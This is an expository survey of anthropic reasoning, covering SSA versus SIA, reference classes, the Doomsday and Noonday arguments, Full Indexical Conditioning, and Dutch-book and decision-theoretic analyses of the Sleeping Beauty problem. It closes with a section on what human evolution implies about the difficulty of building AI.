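Suppose both cosmological theories put Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space, but the second theory's sphere is larger and contains a trillion times as many observers. Everyone can tell whether they are at the centre. SIA now favours neither theory, because both put the same number of people at the centre. But SSA favours the first by about a trillion to one, because we would make up a much larger share of all observers if it were true, so the presumptuous philosopher would be relying on SSA in this case.

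*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives a similar example about the past. Archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans lived, all much like us. A follower of SSA replies that the data must be wrong, because if there had been that many, she would probably have been one of them.

Carlsmith considers SSA's predictions about the future worse still. In one example, you are the only person in existence and are wearing a red jacket. God is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million people in blue jackets or nobody. If all these people are in the reference class, SSA implies that you should be about a million to one confident that he will create nobody. Similarly, if a boulder is rolling towards a puppy and you resolve to create a trillion people unless it swerves, SSA implies that it will almost certainly swerve.

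Ćirković defends SSA against an older version of this objection, in which a world government tries to ward off bursts of radiation from space by promising to build more colonies if they happen. He points out that SSA concerns our credences, which reflect our ignorance, and not the physical chances of the bursts. He adds that it doesn't create a time-travel paradox, in which someone prevents the event that made her journey possible. Neither point makes it reasonable to expect the boulder to swerve. The objection is that your credence in a future chance event shouldn't depend on what would happen afterwards, whether or not anything travels back in time.

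The paper on alternatives to SIA claims that no such case can arise for SIA. That seems too strong, since Carlsmith concedes that something similar can happen with a machine that makes copies of people in exactly your situation. He thinks this version is less troubling. Most ways of creating people would not put them in your situation, so SIA rarely has this effect.

He also connects the presumptuous philosopher to Sleeping Beauty, since a thirder would favour tails by a trillion to one if tails led to a trillion wakings. Anyone who accepts 1/3 but rejects the philosopher's conclusion has to explain why the reasoning fails when the number gets large.

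Nobody should be certain of SIA. Carlsmith suggests that someone who gives SIA 90% credence and SSA 10% might end up about 90% confident of the more populous theory even after the evidence goes against it. This is much less extreme than a trillion to one, but she would still bet against the physicists. He argues mainly that SIA is better than SSA, and leaves open whether a better theory than either exists.

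### Changing the reference class

Followers of SSA can avoid some of these results by choosing a different reference class. If people in the distant future are too different from us to belong to our class, our early birth rank is no reason to think there will be few of them. But it is hard to find a reason for that choice other than wanting to avoid the conclusion.

SSA's answer can depend heavily on who is in your reference class. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God flips a coin. If it lands tails, he creates ten humans in white rooms. If it lands heads, he creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle. You are a human in a white room. If your reference class excludes chimpanzees, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it includes them, you had only a one in ten chance of being human given heads, so the probability of heads falls to 1/11. SSA therefore requires you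 to decide whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee, and it is unclear what facts would settle that.

Even with a fixed reference class, SSA can give different probabilities in similar situations. In a pair of cases that Carlsmith adapts from Armstrong, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. An hour later, he kills the nine in blue if a coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. A survivor who follows SSA gives heads a probability of 10%, since she probably had a blue jacket from the start. In the other case, God creates only the people who would have survived, one in red after heads or nine in blue after tails. SSA now gives heads 50%, while SIA gives 10% in both cases. It seems odd that the survivor's probability under SSA should depend on whether people who are now dead ever existed, when she knows she isn't one of them.

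*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) proposes that your reference class should include exactly those observers you could be, given your background information. This is less arbitrary than choosing a class to suit each problem, but it makes the answer depend on which information counts as background. The Doomsday argument works if you treat your birth rank as new evidence, but fails if your rank is part of the background, because nobody born later then belongs to your class.

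### The Noonday argument

Lacki begins with a version of the Doomsday argument from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If your birth rank is a random draw, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5% of all births. With 109 billion births so far, this implies with 95% confidence that between about 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion people are yet to be born.

A teacher in Lacki's parable applies Gott's method to the middle of history. The teacher reasons that Copernicus taught us we are not at the centre of things, so we should assume that we are not in the middle 5% of human births. We can then be 95% confident that the number of people yet to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or many trillions. If your birth rank really is a random draw, this "Noonday argument" is as valid as Gott's, and so is one that rules out being close to a third of the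 way through history. The Doomsday argument therefore can't rest on the worry that it would be strange to live near the beginning.

Lacki finds the real source in the version that uses Bayes' rule. If N people ever live, the probability of having any particular rank is 1/N, whether we count from the beginning, the end or the middle, so it shrinks as the population grows. Because this is true of every rank, not only early ones, the same reasoning counts against every large population of observers, including aliens, animals and other people.

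Suppose you give a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. If solipsism is true, you were certain to be the one observer who exists. If the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived were all real, the chance of being you was one in 10¹¹. SSA therefore gives:

P(solipsism | you are you) ≈ 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.99

Counting observer-moments makes this worse. Lacki assumes that it takes 100 seconds to notice that one exists and that the average human life has lasted ten years, since so many people have died young. Each life then contains about three million moments. The factor favouring the idea that only your present moment exists rises to about 3 × 10¹⁷, so you would have to doubt your own past as well as other people.

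To solve this, Lacki describes the hypotheses in more detail. Solipsism leaves open which of the 10¹¹ apparent people is the real one, so Lacki divides it into 10¹¹ versions, one for each person, and gives each an equal share of solipsism's prior. Only the version in which you are the real one fits your evidence. Solipsism therefore loses the same factor of 10¹¹ as the ordinary view, and your credence in it stays at one in a billion.

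More generally, Lacki thinks the trouble comes from combining facts about the world and facts about your place in it in a single set of probabilities. In one variant of Sleeping Beauty, Beauty knows that she will go through both a one-day experiment and a two-day experiment. She is unsure only about her place in the world, and her credence that she is in the short experiment should be 1/3. In another variant, the experimenters choose one of the two experiments, but wake her on only one day of the long one. She is then unsure only about the world, and her credence in the short experiment should be 1/2. The original problem involves both kinds of uncertainty.

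Lacki would give Beauty one set of credences about which experiment is taking place and a separate set, for each experiment, about what day it is. When she learns that it is Monday, only the second set changes, because she wakes on Monday in either experiment. Her credence in the short experiment therefore stays at 1/2, as double halfers say. Similarly, someone has your birth rank whether humanity ends soon or lasts for millions of years. When you learn that it is yours, you learn where you are in history, but not how long history will be.

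This blocks both the Doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher, but it creates a problem that Lacki admits. Suppose that Beauty wakes on either Monday or Tuesday in the short experiment, without knowing which, and on both days in the long one. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, her credence in the long experiment goes up, because a Monday waking was certain there and uncertain in the short one. It goes up for the same reason if they tell her that it is Tuesday. She can therefore predict the change before they tell her the day. Technicolor Beauty causes the same problem for halfers, with colours in place of days. Lacki suggests a possible repair but has not worked out the rules for it.

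### Existing and being sampled

Brewer and colleagues take a different approach with Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), an idea that Neal mentioned briefly in 2006 and that they develop in detail. It combines SSA's random draw with the probability that you exist in the first place:

P(you exist and are sampled) = P(you exist) × P(you are sampled | you exist)

The first factor is the one FNC uses, and the second comes from SSA. Brewer and colleagues suggest imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them the user will be, so each has a probability of 1/N, even if nobody carries out an actual draw.

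In the example of Alice, who was born in Wales but doesn't know any country's population, let W and U be the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of having exactly Alice's characteristics and memories. If the reference class is everyone in the two countries, the likelihood of her evidence is:

(W × ε) × 1/(W + U) = ε × W/(W + U)

This depends on the Welsh share of the combined population but not on how large that population is. If Alice initially considered every possible share equally likely, her credence that Wales has more people than the United States should rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales actually has fewer people, but Alice has very little evidence.

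If the class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood depends on the Welsh share of that larger population. We can write this share as a product:

Welsh share of the total = UK share of the total × Welsh share of the UK

Alice's birthplace is evidence that each share on the right is higher. According to Brewer and colleagues, the two classes seem to conflict only when we write the unknowns as population sizes instead of proportions. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) made a similar suggestion earlier. Someone born at 56 degrees north can use the number of people born further south to estimate the number born further north, whether among Scots, Britons or Europeans. These estimates don't conflict, because each is for the total of a different class.

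The class must still be large enough for the question. If Alice's class contained only herself, the second factor would always be 1, and FIC would become FNC. Brewer and colleagues want to avoid this because they think FNC is presumptuous, and they use the question of how common life is to show why.

Suppose the universe has N sites where life could arise. At each site, life arises with probability θ. If it does, conscious observers follow with probability φ, and those observers include someone exactly like Alice with probability ε. The chance that someone exactly like Alice exists is then about N × θ × φ × ε, so under FNC her existence favours high values of θ. Brewer and colleagues use a prior that treats each tenfold range of θ as equally likely, for example from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. If the lowest possible value is 10⁻¹², the prior probability that θ is greater than 0.001 is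 1/4. FNC raises it to 99.9%. Alice could reach this conclusion without knowing anything about planets or chemistry.

FIC does not have this result. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is about M × ε, and the chance that she is the one sampled is 1/M. The two Ms cancel, leaving ε as long as anyone exists at all. The likelihood is therefore ε multiplied by the probability that there is at least one observer:

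ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ]

With a million sites, this increases until θφ is around one in a million and then levels off. Alice can rule out values so low that probably nobody would exist, but she can infer little else from her existence. If there are enough sites that observers almost certainly exist even at the lowest values, her credence that θ is greater than 0.001 stays at 1/4. This agrees with Bostrom's condition for comparing Easy with Rare, which is that intelligent life was likely to evolve somewhere under both hypotheses.

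FIC therefore avoids SIA's best-known problem, but it keeps SSA's. Alice's birth rank is one of her characteristics, so there is only one place in human history where she could exist. If N humans ever live and N is at least as large as her rank, the likelihood is:

ε × 1/N

This again favours 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000. Brewer and colleagues accept this result. If Alice somehow learned that she was the last human alive, FIC would favour a small past population. They think this is also correct, but add that she would probably know enough history for it to make little difference. They also accept that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about populations would assign a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. Any statistical method misleads the few people who happen to get unusual data.

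The Doomsday argument also shows that the choice of class can still matter. Suppose that 10¹⁸ aliens exist however long humanity lasts. If the class contains only humans, Alice's evidence favours the smaller human total by a factor of 1,000. If it includes the aliens, the factor is:

(10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹⁴) / (10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.0002

The argument then has almost no effect. Both classes include all humans, so both seem large enough for a question about the human total. Writing the unknowns as proportions doesn't remove the difference, because the human share of all observers depends on how long humanity lasts. Brewer and colleagues notice a similar difference when they compare our species with the whole genus *Homo*, and leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work.

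FIC also gives the same answer as SSA about the fair coin. The person in the red jacket exists whether or not God later creates a million others, so the first factor is the same either way. The second is 1 if he creates nobody else and about one in a million if he does. Under FIC, she should therefore be almost certain that the coin, which he has not yet tossed, will land on the side that leads him to create nobody else. This is harder to excuse as the bad luck of a few people with unusual data, because about half of the people who could be in her position would be wrong.

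## Can bets settle who is right?

Each rule for counting observers leads to some conclusion that its critics refuse to accept, so philosophers have looked for a more practical test. If Beauty's credence leads her to take bets that lose money however the coin lands, perhaps the credence is wrong. But the bets she takes also depend on how they pay out and on what she assumes about her choices at other wakings.

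### Break-even prices

Suppose the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket at each waking that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. On Sunday she can work out what the ticket is worth. If she buys it for x at every waking, she gains 1 − x after heads and loses 2x after tails, so her expected gain is:

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × 2x = 1/2 − 3x/2

She breaks even when x is 1/3. Now suppose that only Monday's purchase counts, and the experimenters refund anything she pays on Tuesday. After tails she then loses only x:

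1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

The break-even price is now 1/2. Halfers and thirders agree about both prices because the calculations use only Sunday's credence of 1/2 in heads. A thirder also arrives at both prices when she wakes. If only Monday's purchase counts, she can ignore T2, and her credences in H1 and T1 are equal, so she will pay up to 1/2. So paying 1/2 for the ticket doesn't show that she is a halfer.

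### A sure loss for halfers

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock described one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 at even odds that the coin will land tails. Each time she wakes, she bets 10 at even odds that it landed heads.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 15 on tails | −15 | +15 |
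| Monday, 10 on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday, 10 on heads | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer thinks each of these bets is fair, and a tiny bonus on each would make her want to take them. Yet she loses 5 however the coin lands, because she bets on heads twice if it lands tails. A thirder refuses the bet offered on waking because she expects to lose 10/3 on it.

Zhang replies that if Beauty knew about the bets beforehand, she could refuse to take part in the experiment. That would save her money, but it would not make her choices consistent. On Sunday, she expects the bets offered on waking to cost her 5 on average, so she would pay up to 5 to cancel them, yet when she wakes she is happy to take them.

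Hitchcock describes a similar book against thirders to show why it fails. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 at even odds on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin landed tails, a fair price if her credence in tails is 2/3. She again loses 5 either way, but only if the bookmaker avoids selling her the ticket on Tuesday too. If he sold it on both days, she would gain 5 after tails. If she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer, and she would refuse because her credence in tails would fall to 1/2. The bookmaker in the book against halfers needs no such advantage, because he could sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty and still make the same offers. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, also finds that thirders are safe from Dutch books spread over time, and argues that their credences satisfy the standard Bayesian principles once the problem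 is set out correctly.

### Treating the choices as linked

Hitchcock's argument assumes that Beauty considers only the bet in front of her. This fits causal decision theory, which tells people to choose by what an act would bring about, since taking the bet today doesn't cause her to take it on the other day. Evidential decision theory tells them to choose by what an act is evidence for. The two tails wakings are exactly alike, so if Beauty takes the bet now, she can be confident that she takes it both times. An evidential halfer therefore expects to win 10 after heads but lose 20 after tails:

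1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5

Beauty refuses the bet, so the Dutch book fails. Rachael Briggs later proved more generally that if every waking feels the same, causal thirders and evidential halfers take the same bets, and neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book. If a possible world contains N wakings, a causal thirder multiplies her credence in it by N, while an evidential halfer multiplies the winnings or losses by N, so both get the same total.

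The other two combinations multiply by N either twice or not at all. The table shows the most each kind of Beauty would pay for the ticket on heads when she wakes, assuming halfers consider the two tails wakings equally likely.

| Beauty | Every purchase counts | Only Monday's purchase counts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
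| Evidential thirder | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Briggs also devised a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 on heads at even odds. At each waking, she takes a second bet, which loses 20 if the coin landed heads and wins 5 if it landed tails. This bet looks fair to her because she expects to win it twice after tails: 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. Together, though, the bets lose her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

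Zhang concludes that Beauty should be an evidential halfer, partly because causal decision theory normally applies when the other relevant facts are already settled, and on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice. But the theory requires only that Monday's choice not affect Tuesday's, and the drug ensures this.

Followers of David Lewis who use evidential decision theory can still accept bets that guarantee a loss. Kai Draper and Joel Pust proposed telling Beauty that it is Monday before offering her a bet. Suppose she has taken Hitchcock's Sunday bet, learns that it is Monday, and is offered a second bet that wins 10 if the coin landed heads and loses 20 if it landed tails. Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads makes this bet fair, but if she accepts it, she again loses 5 overall either way. Linking her choices doesn't help her avoid the loss, because she gets this offer only once. A double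 halfer would refuse the second bet.

### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof requires all wakings to feel the same. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this requirement. In this version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she still has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

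On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that pays her 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and costs her 20 if it isn't. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that costs her 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and pays her 9 if it isn't.

| Monday | Tuesday | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
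| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the second row, and the other three are equally likely, so her credence that Tuesday's room is grey is 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this, since each remaining row contains one white waking. A causal decision theorist refuses the bet:

2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2

An evidential decision theorist notices that the bets treat white and black alike. If she accepts in a white room, she would surely accept in a black one, so she expects to win twice unless Tuesday's room is grey:

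2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room too, so she is certain to lose 2. Her mistake is to count what she would win in black rooms but not what she would lose there. She leaves out those losses because they could happen only if the second row were true, and she ruled that out when she saw white walls.

She could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, and the Dutch book still works if she is only 99% sure that she would make the same choice in both. A supporter of evidential decision theory might decide not to apply it to a person's own choices at other times, but it isn't clear how to justify that restriction, and halfers need the theory to apply to those choices to avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book. The example isn't evidence against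 a credence of 1/2 in the original problem, but it makes evidential decision theory a less reliable defence for halfers.

### When winnings add up

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) proves that in additive games, a causal thirder who makes the best choice at each waking also gets the highest possible expected total, as calculated on Sunday. Conitzer defines these as games in which Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she later learns, and what each choice earns doesn't depend on her other choices.

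In the proof, the Sunday calculation weights the payoff at each waking by the chance of the coin result that leads to it. When a thirder wakes, her credence in each waking she can't tell apart from the present one is proportional to that same chance. She therefore ranks the options in the same order as the Sunday calculation does.

A causal halfer sometimes chooses differently. Suppose Beauty presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails.

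| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total on Sunday | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Causal thirder at each waking | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33 |
| Causal halfer at each waking | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |

The halfer presses Left and ends up with less on average. The theorem also rules out Dutch books against causal thirders if Beauty knows the betting rules in advance, her bets don't affect one another or her wakings, and she gets the same offer at wakings she can't tell apart.

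In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) nevertheless gives a Dutch book against thirders who use causal decision theory, in a more general version of the problem. If Conitzer's theorem is correct, that version must violate one of the theorem's conditions. Korzukhin suggests that the fault lies with causal decision theory, which can let outcomes the bettor knows to be impossible affect her choice.

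Outside additive games, thirders can do worse than halfers. In a game devised by Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and each time she presses Left or Right. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets a single payment for all four days:

| Choices after tails | Payment |
|---|---|
| Left every day | $100 |
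| Right every day | $200 |
| Left on Monday, Right at least once later | $200 |
| Right on Monday, Left at least once later | $100 |

Always pressing Left has an expected value of 1/2 × 400 + 1/2 × 100 = $250, while always pressing Right pays $200. On waking, a thirder gives credence 1/5 to heads, 1/5 to tails and Monday, and 3/5 to tails and a later day. Suppose she believes that she presses Left at any other wakings. Then her expected payments are:

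Left: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 100 = $160

Right: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 200 = $180

If she instead believes she presses Right at her other awakenings, pressing Left is worth $180 and pressing Right is worth $200. A causal thirder therefore presses Right whichever she believes, and gives up $50 on average. A halfer presses Left because she gives the $400 prize more weight.

Conitzer doubts that we can learn anything about credences from this, because a similar problem arises when nobody disagrees about them. His game has no coin, and Beauty wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she presses Left at the other two wakings, switching to Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at the others, pressing Right again raises it from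 nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

In another version, a biased coin has a 99% chance of starting this game. Otherwise Beauty plays a simpler game, in which she still wakes three times but gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she correctly believes that the first game is 99% likely, she still always presses Right and can expect $99. If she wrongly believes that the simpler game is 99% likely, she always presses Left and can expect $201. The false belief raises her expected winnings, so in games like these her winnings are a poor guide to whether her credence is correct.

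### Choosing a policy without a credence

Shaw concludes that self-locating credences sometimes don't affect what it is rational to do. Armstrong goes further with anthropic decision theory, which doesn't assign Beauty a credence when she wakes. It uses only the chances that everyone accepts, such as 1/2 for the coin landing heads. Beauty treats her choice as linked to those of her identical copies and picks the policy that would be best if they all followed it.

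Which policy is best depends on how much the copies care about one another. Suppose each can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If Beauty cares about the total gain, two coupons count after tails:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

If she cares about the total gain, she will pay up to £2/3, like a thirder. If she cares about the average gain per copy, the two purchases she makes when the coin lands tails count as one, and she will pay only up to £1/2, like a halfer. In the ordinary experiment, one woman collects all the money on Wednesday, so it seems natural to care about the total. The average makes more sense in Armstrong's incubator, where the copies are separate people.

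A selfish copy can behave in either way. In the incubator, call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that each has an equal chance of being the one created after heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, then half of the time after heads she doesn't exist and pays nothing:

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x = 1/2 − 3x/4

She will pay up to £2/3. If she cares about anyone with her exact state of mind when only one copy exists, she counts a purchase by Snow White after heads as her own and will pay only up to £1/2.

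Copies that differ slightly can still cooperate if they share what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking. This is a belief about how their choices are connected that comes true if they all hold it. For identical copies, "we will choose alike" is such a belief, but "we will choose differently" is not. People with different interests may also have to agree on how to divide the gains, a problem Armstrong leaves open.

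The theory gives a new account of the presumptuous philosopher. If he cares only about himself, he accepts only even odds on which universe is real, because he would collect a single prize in either. If he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he accepts enormous odds in favour of the larger universe, because a correct bet there would pay a huge number of them. Those odds therefore no longer reflect a strange belief about physics.

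Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in a similar way. Suppose humanity is equally likely to total 200 billion or 200 trillion people. Someone who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity reaches the larger number and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. She values the coin coupon about 500 times as much, because £1 raises the average more when fewer people share it, not because she expects doom. This explains why a person might bet as if doom were near, but not how confident of doom she should be.

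### Can causal reasoning reach the best plan?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, keep the credence and ask when causal decision theory can still justify the policy that looks best in advance. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which one box visibly contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them. But if you could have chosen a policy in advance, you would have decided to take only the closed box.

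Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. An AI system that can't tell its runs apart is in a similar position. If you give each possibility a credence of 1/2, taking only the closed box has a causal advantage:

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

If you are in the simulation, your choice fills the box. If you aren't, you give up $1,000.

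A less accurate predictor recreates the Sleeping Beauty problem. It tosses a coin and fills the box at random after heads, but simulates you after tails. You make one choice after heads and two after tails, one of them in the simulation. A thirder assigns a credence of 1/3 to being in the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that a thirder who uses causal decision theory can endorse the best plan when the only other choices that depend on yours are those of your exact copies.

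Cooper and colleagues extend this result to looser connections, in which the chance that someone else acts in a certain way depends on the chance that you do. In one example, Dorothea chooses whether to cooperate with or betray her twin Theodora, who wakes twice and faces the same choice each time. Dorothea can model Theodora as simulating her three times at each waking and usually copying what most of the simulations do. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

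Such a model with a fixed number of simulations works only for some connections. If the connection is continuous (has no sudden jumps), a series of simulation models can approximate it more and more closely. If it also has a definite slope everywhere, a rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding supplies credences under which causal decision theory can endorse every policy that is best in advance, and the rule doesn't need to describe actual simulations. In some cases with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-location supplies such credences.

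Beauty may not find the best plan even if she could endorse it. In Conitzer's game with three wakings, if she may choose at random, the best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 15% each time, which is worth about $221. If she expects to follow this plan at her other wakings, she has no reason to depart from it now. But if she expects always to press Right, she has no reason to depart from that either, and she gets only $100. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes the best plan in advance from policies that are stable in this sense. It shows that the policies stable for a causal thirder are exactly those that meet a standard mathematical condition for a maximum. The best plan meets this condition, but worse plans can too.

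The credences in these results are also chosen to fit the decision problem. If the predictor studies your habits and never simulates you, a credence of 1/2 that you are a simulation may lead you to choose well, but it would be odd to treat your winnings as evidence that the credence is correct.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

Most betting arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that this can ruin her when she bets repeatedly, because someone who keeps staking everything on favourable bets will eventually lose it all. Abramowitz instead has her use the Kelly criterion, which sets the share of her wealth to stake on each bet so that her wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

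Beauty stakes a share b of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, without knowing how much she has. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b, and tails multiplies it by (1 + b)². Over many experiments, about half the tosses land each way, so she should maximise:

(1 − b) × (1 + b)²

This is greatest when b is 1/3. One heads and one tails then multiply her wealth by 2/3 × 16/9 = 32/27, or about 9% growth per experiment. Under the Kelly criterion, the best stake for a single bet at even odds is p − (1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. A stake of 1/3 corresponds to a p of 2/3, the thirder's credence in tails. On Sunday the best stake is zero, which corresponds to a p of 1/2.

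Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow is safe from Dutch books, provided that she gets the same offer at every waking. A halfer who follows the same rule can lose money however the coin lands. Suppose she can double her wealth on Sunday if the coin lands tails, at the risk of losing slightly more than a third of it if it lands heads. On each waking, she can gain half of her wealth if the coin landed heads or lose slightly less than a third if it landed tails. She accepts both offers because she considers heads and tails equally likely each time. Heads leaves her with slightly less than she started with, and tails leaves her with about 8/9 of it.

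The halfer in this argument still ignores her other waking. An evidential halfer would count the tails result twice, turn down the offer on waking, and choose the same stake of 1/3 when she can set her own. The calculation uses the coin's ordinary odds and the fact that tails brings two bets, so it doesn't show that her credence in tails is 2/3.

### From bets to beliefs

A halfer can say that Beauty's bets do not reveal her credence because she bets twice if the coin lands tails. If a bookmaker tossed a fair coin and doubled your stake on any toss you lost, you would refuse to bet at even odds, but you wouldn't doubt that the coin was fair. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz rejects the idea that credences and betting odds differ in this way, but he also denies that a halfer is irrational merely because she is open to a Dutch book.

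The bets do raise problems for particular combinations of belief and decision theory. If Beauty wants the largest total winnings by Wednesday, both a causal halfer and an evidential thirder will sometimes act against the plan they would have made on Sunday. A causal halfer could reply that once she is awake, she should do what seems best given her present beliefs, even if it departs from Sunday's plan. Conitzer expects committed halfers to say this, and he doesn't think his theorem settles the matter.

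He also considers a Beauty whose choices would reveal her beliefs more clearly. She receives any chocolate she wins immediately after each guess and cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes, so her other wakings don't matter to her. If a correct guess of either heads or tails wins one piece, a thirder will guess tails and a halfer will have no preference. But to say which of them is reasoning correctly, we would already have to know whether Beauty's credence in tails should be 2/3 or 1/2.

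## What does our own evolution tell us about how hard AI is to build?

Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence, so engineers who do have foresight should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making this argument in the 1970s. He compared AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

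Shulman and Bostrom think the argument needs a further premise, that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. If that is true, engineers might succeed with methods of their own, since a problem that blind search can solve is unlikely to be extremely difficult. They might also use evolutionary algorithms, which imitate evolution by creating many variants, keeping the best ones and repeating. But if evolution needed trials on a vast number of planets to produce one intelligent species, our existence gives us little reason to expect either approach to work.

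We can't support the premise just by pointing to ourselves. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with echolocation, which also evolved on Earth. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% possibility 100 times as likely as the 1% possibility, because we could easily have found ourselves on a planet without it. Intelligence is different because all observers would find it on their own planet.

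### What SIA and SSA imply

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. As with Easy and Rare, the comparison assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere in either case.

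Someone who follows SIA and starts from even odds should consider Non-hard Intelligence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers in our situation. Even if all the other evidence, including biology, favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, she would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that she should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence.

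They qualify this, because SIA counts only observers in our situation, and very easy evolution could make our situation less common. Our species appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within the first few hundred million years, there would be more civilizations but fewer late ones like ours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years. We also see no aliens, who might have colonized the Earth before we evolved if intelligence were common. SIA can accommodate this by favouring explanations on which civilizations often arise but seldom spread.

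The possibility that we live in a computer simulation complicates the count further. If simulated people can be conscious, the number of observers like us may depend mostly on how much computing power advanced civilizations control. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of the available resources, additional civilizations add few observers. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with intelligence so rare that most of those resources go unused.

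Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds don't change, because every member of the class will find that intelligence evolved in its past under both scenarios. FIC gives nearly the same result, since it rules out only scenarios in which probably nobody would exist.

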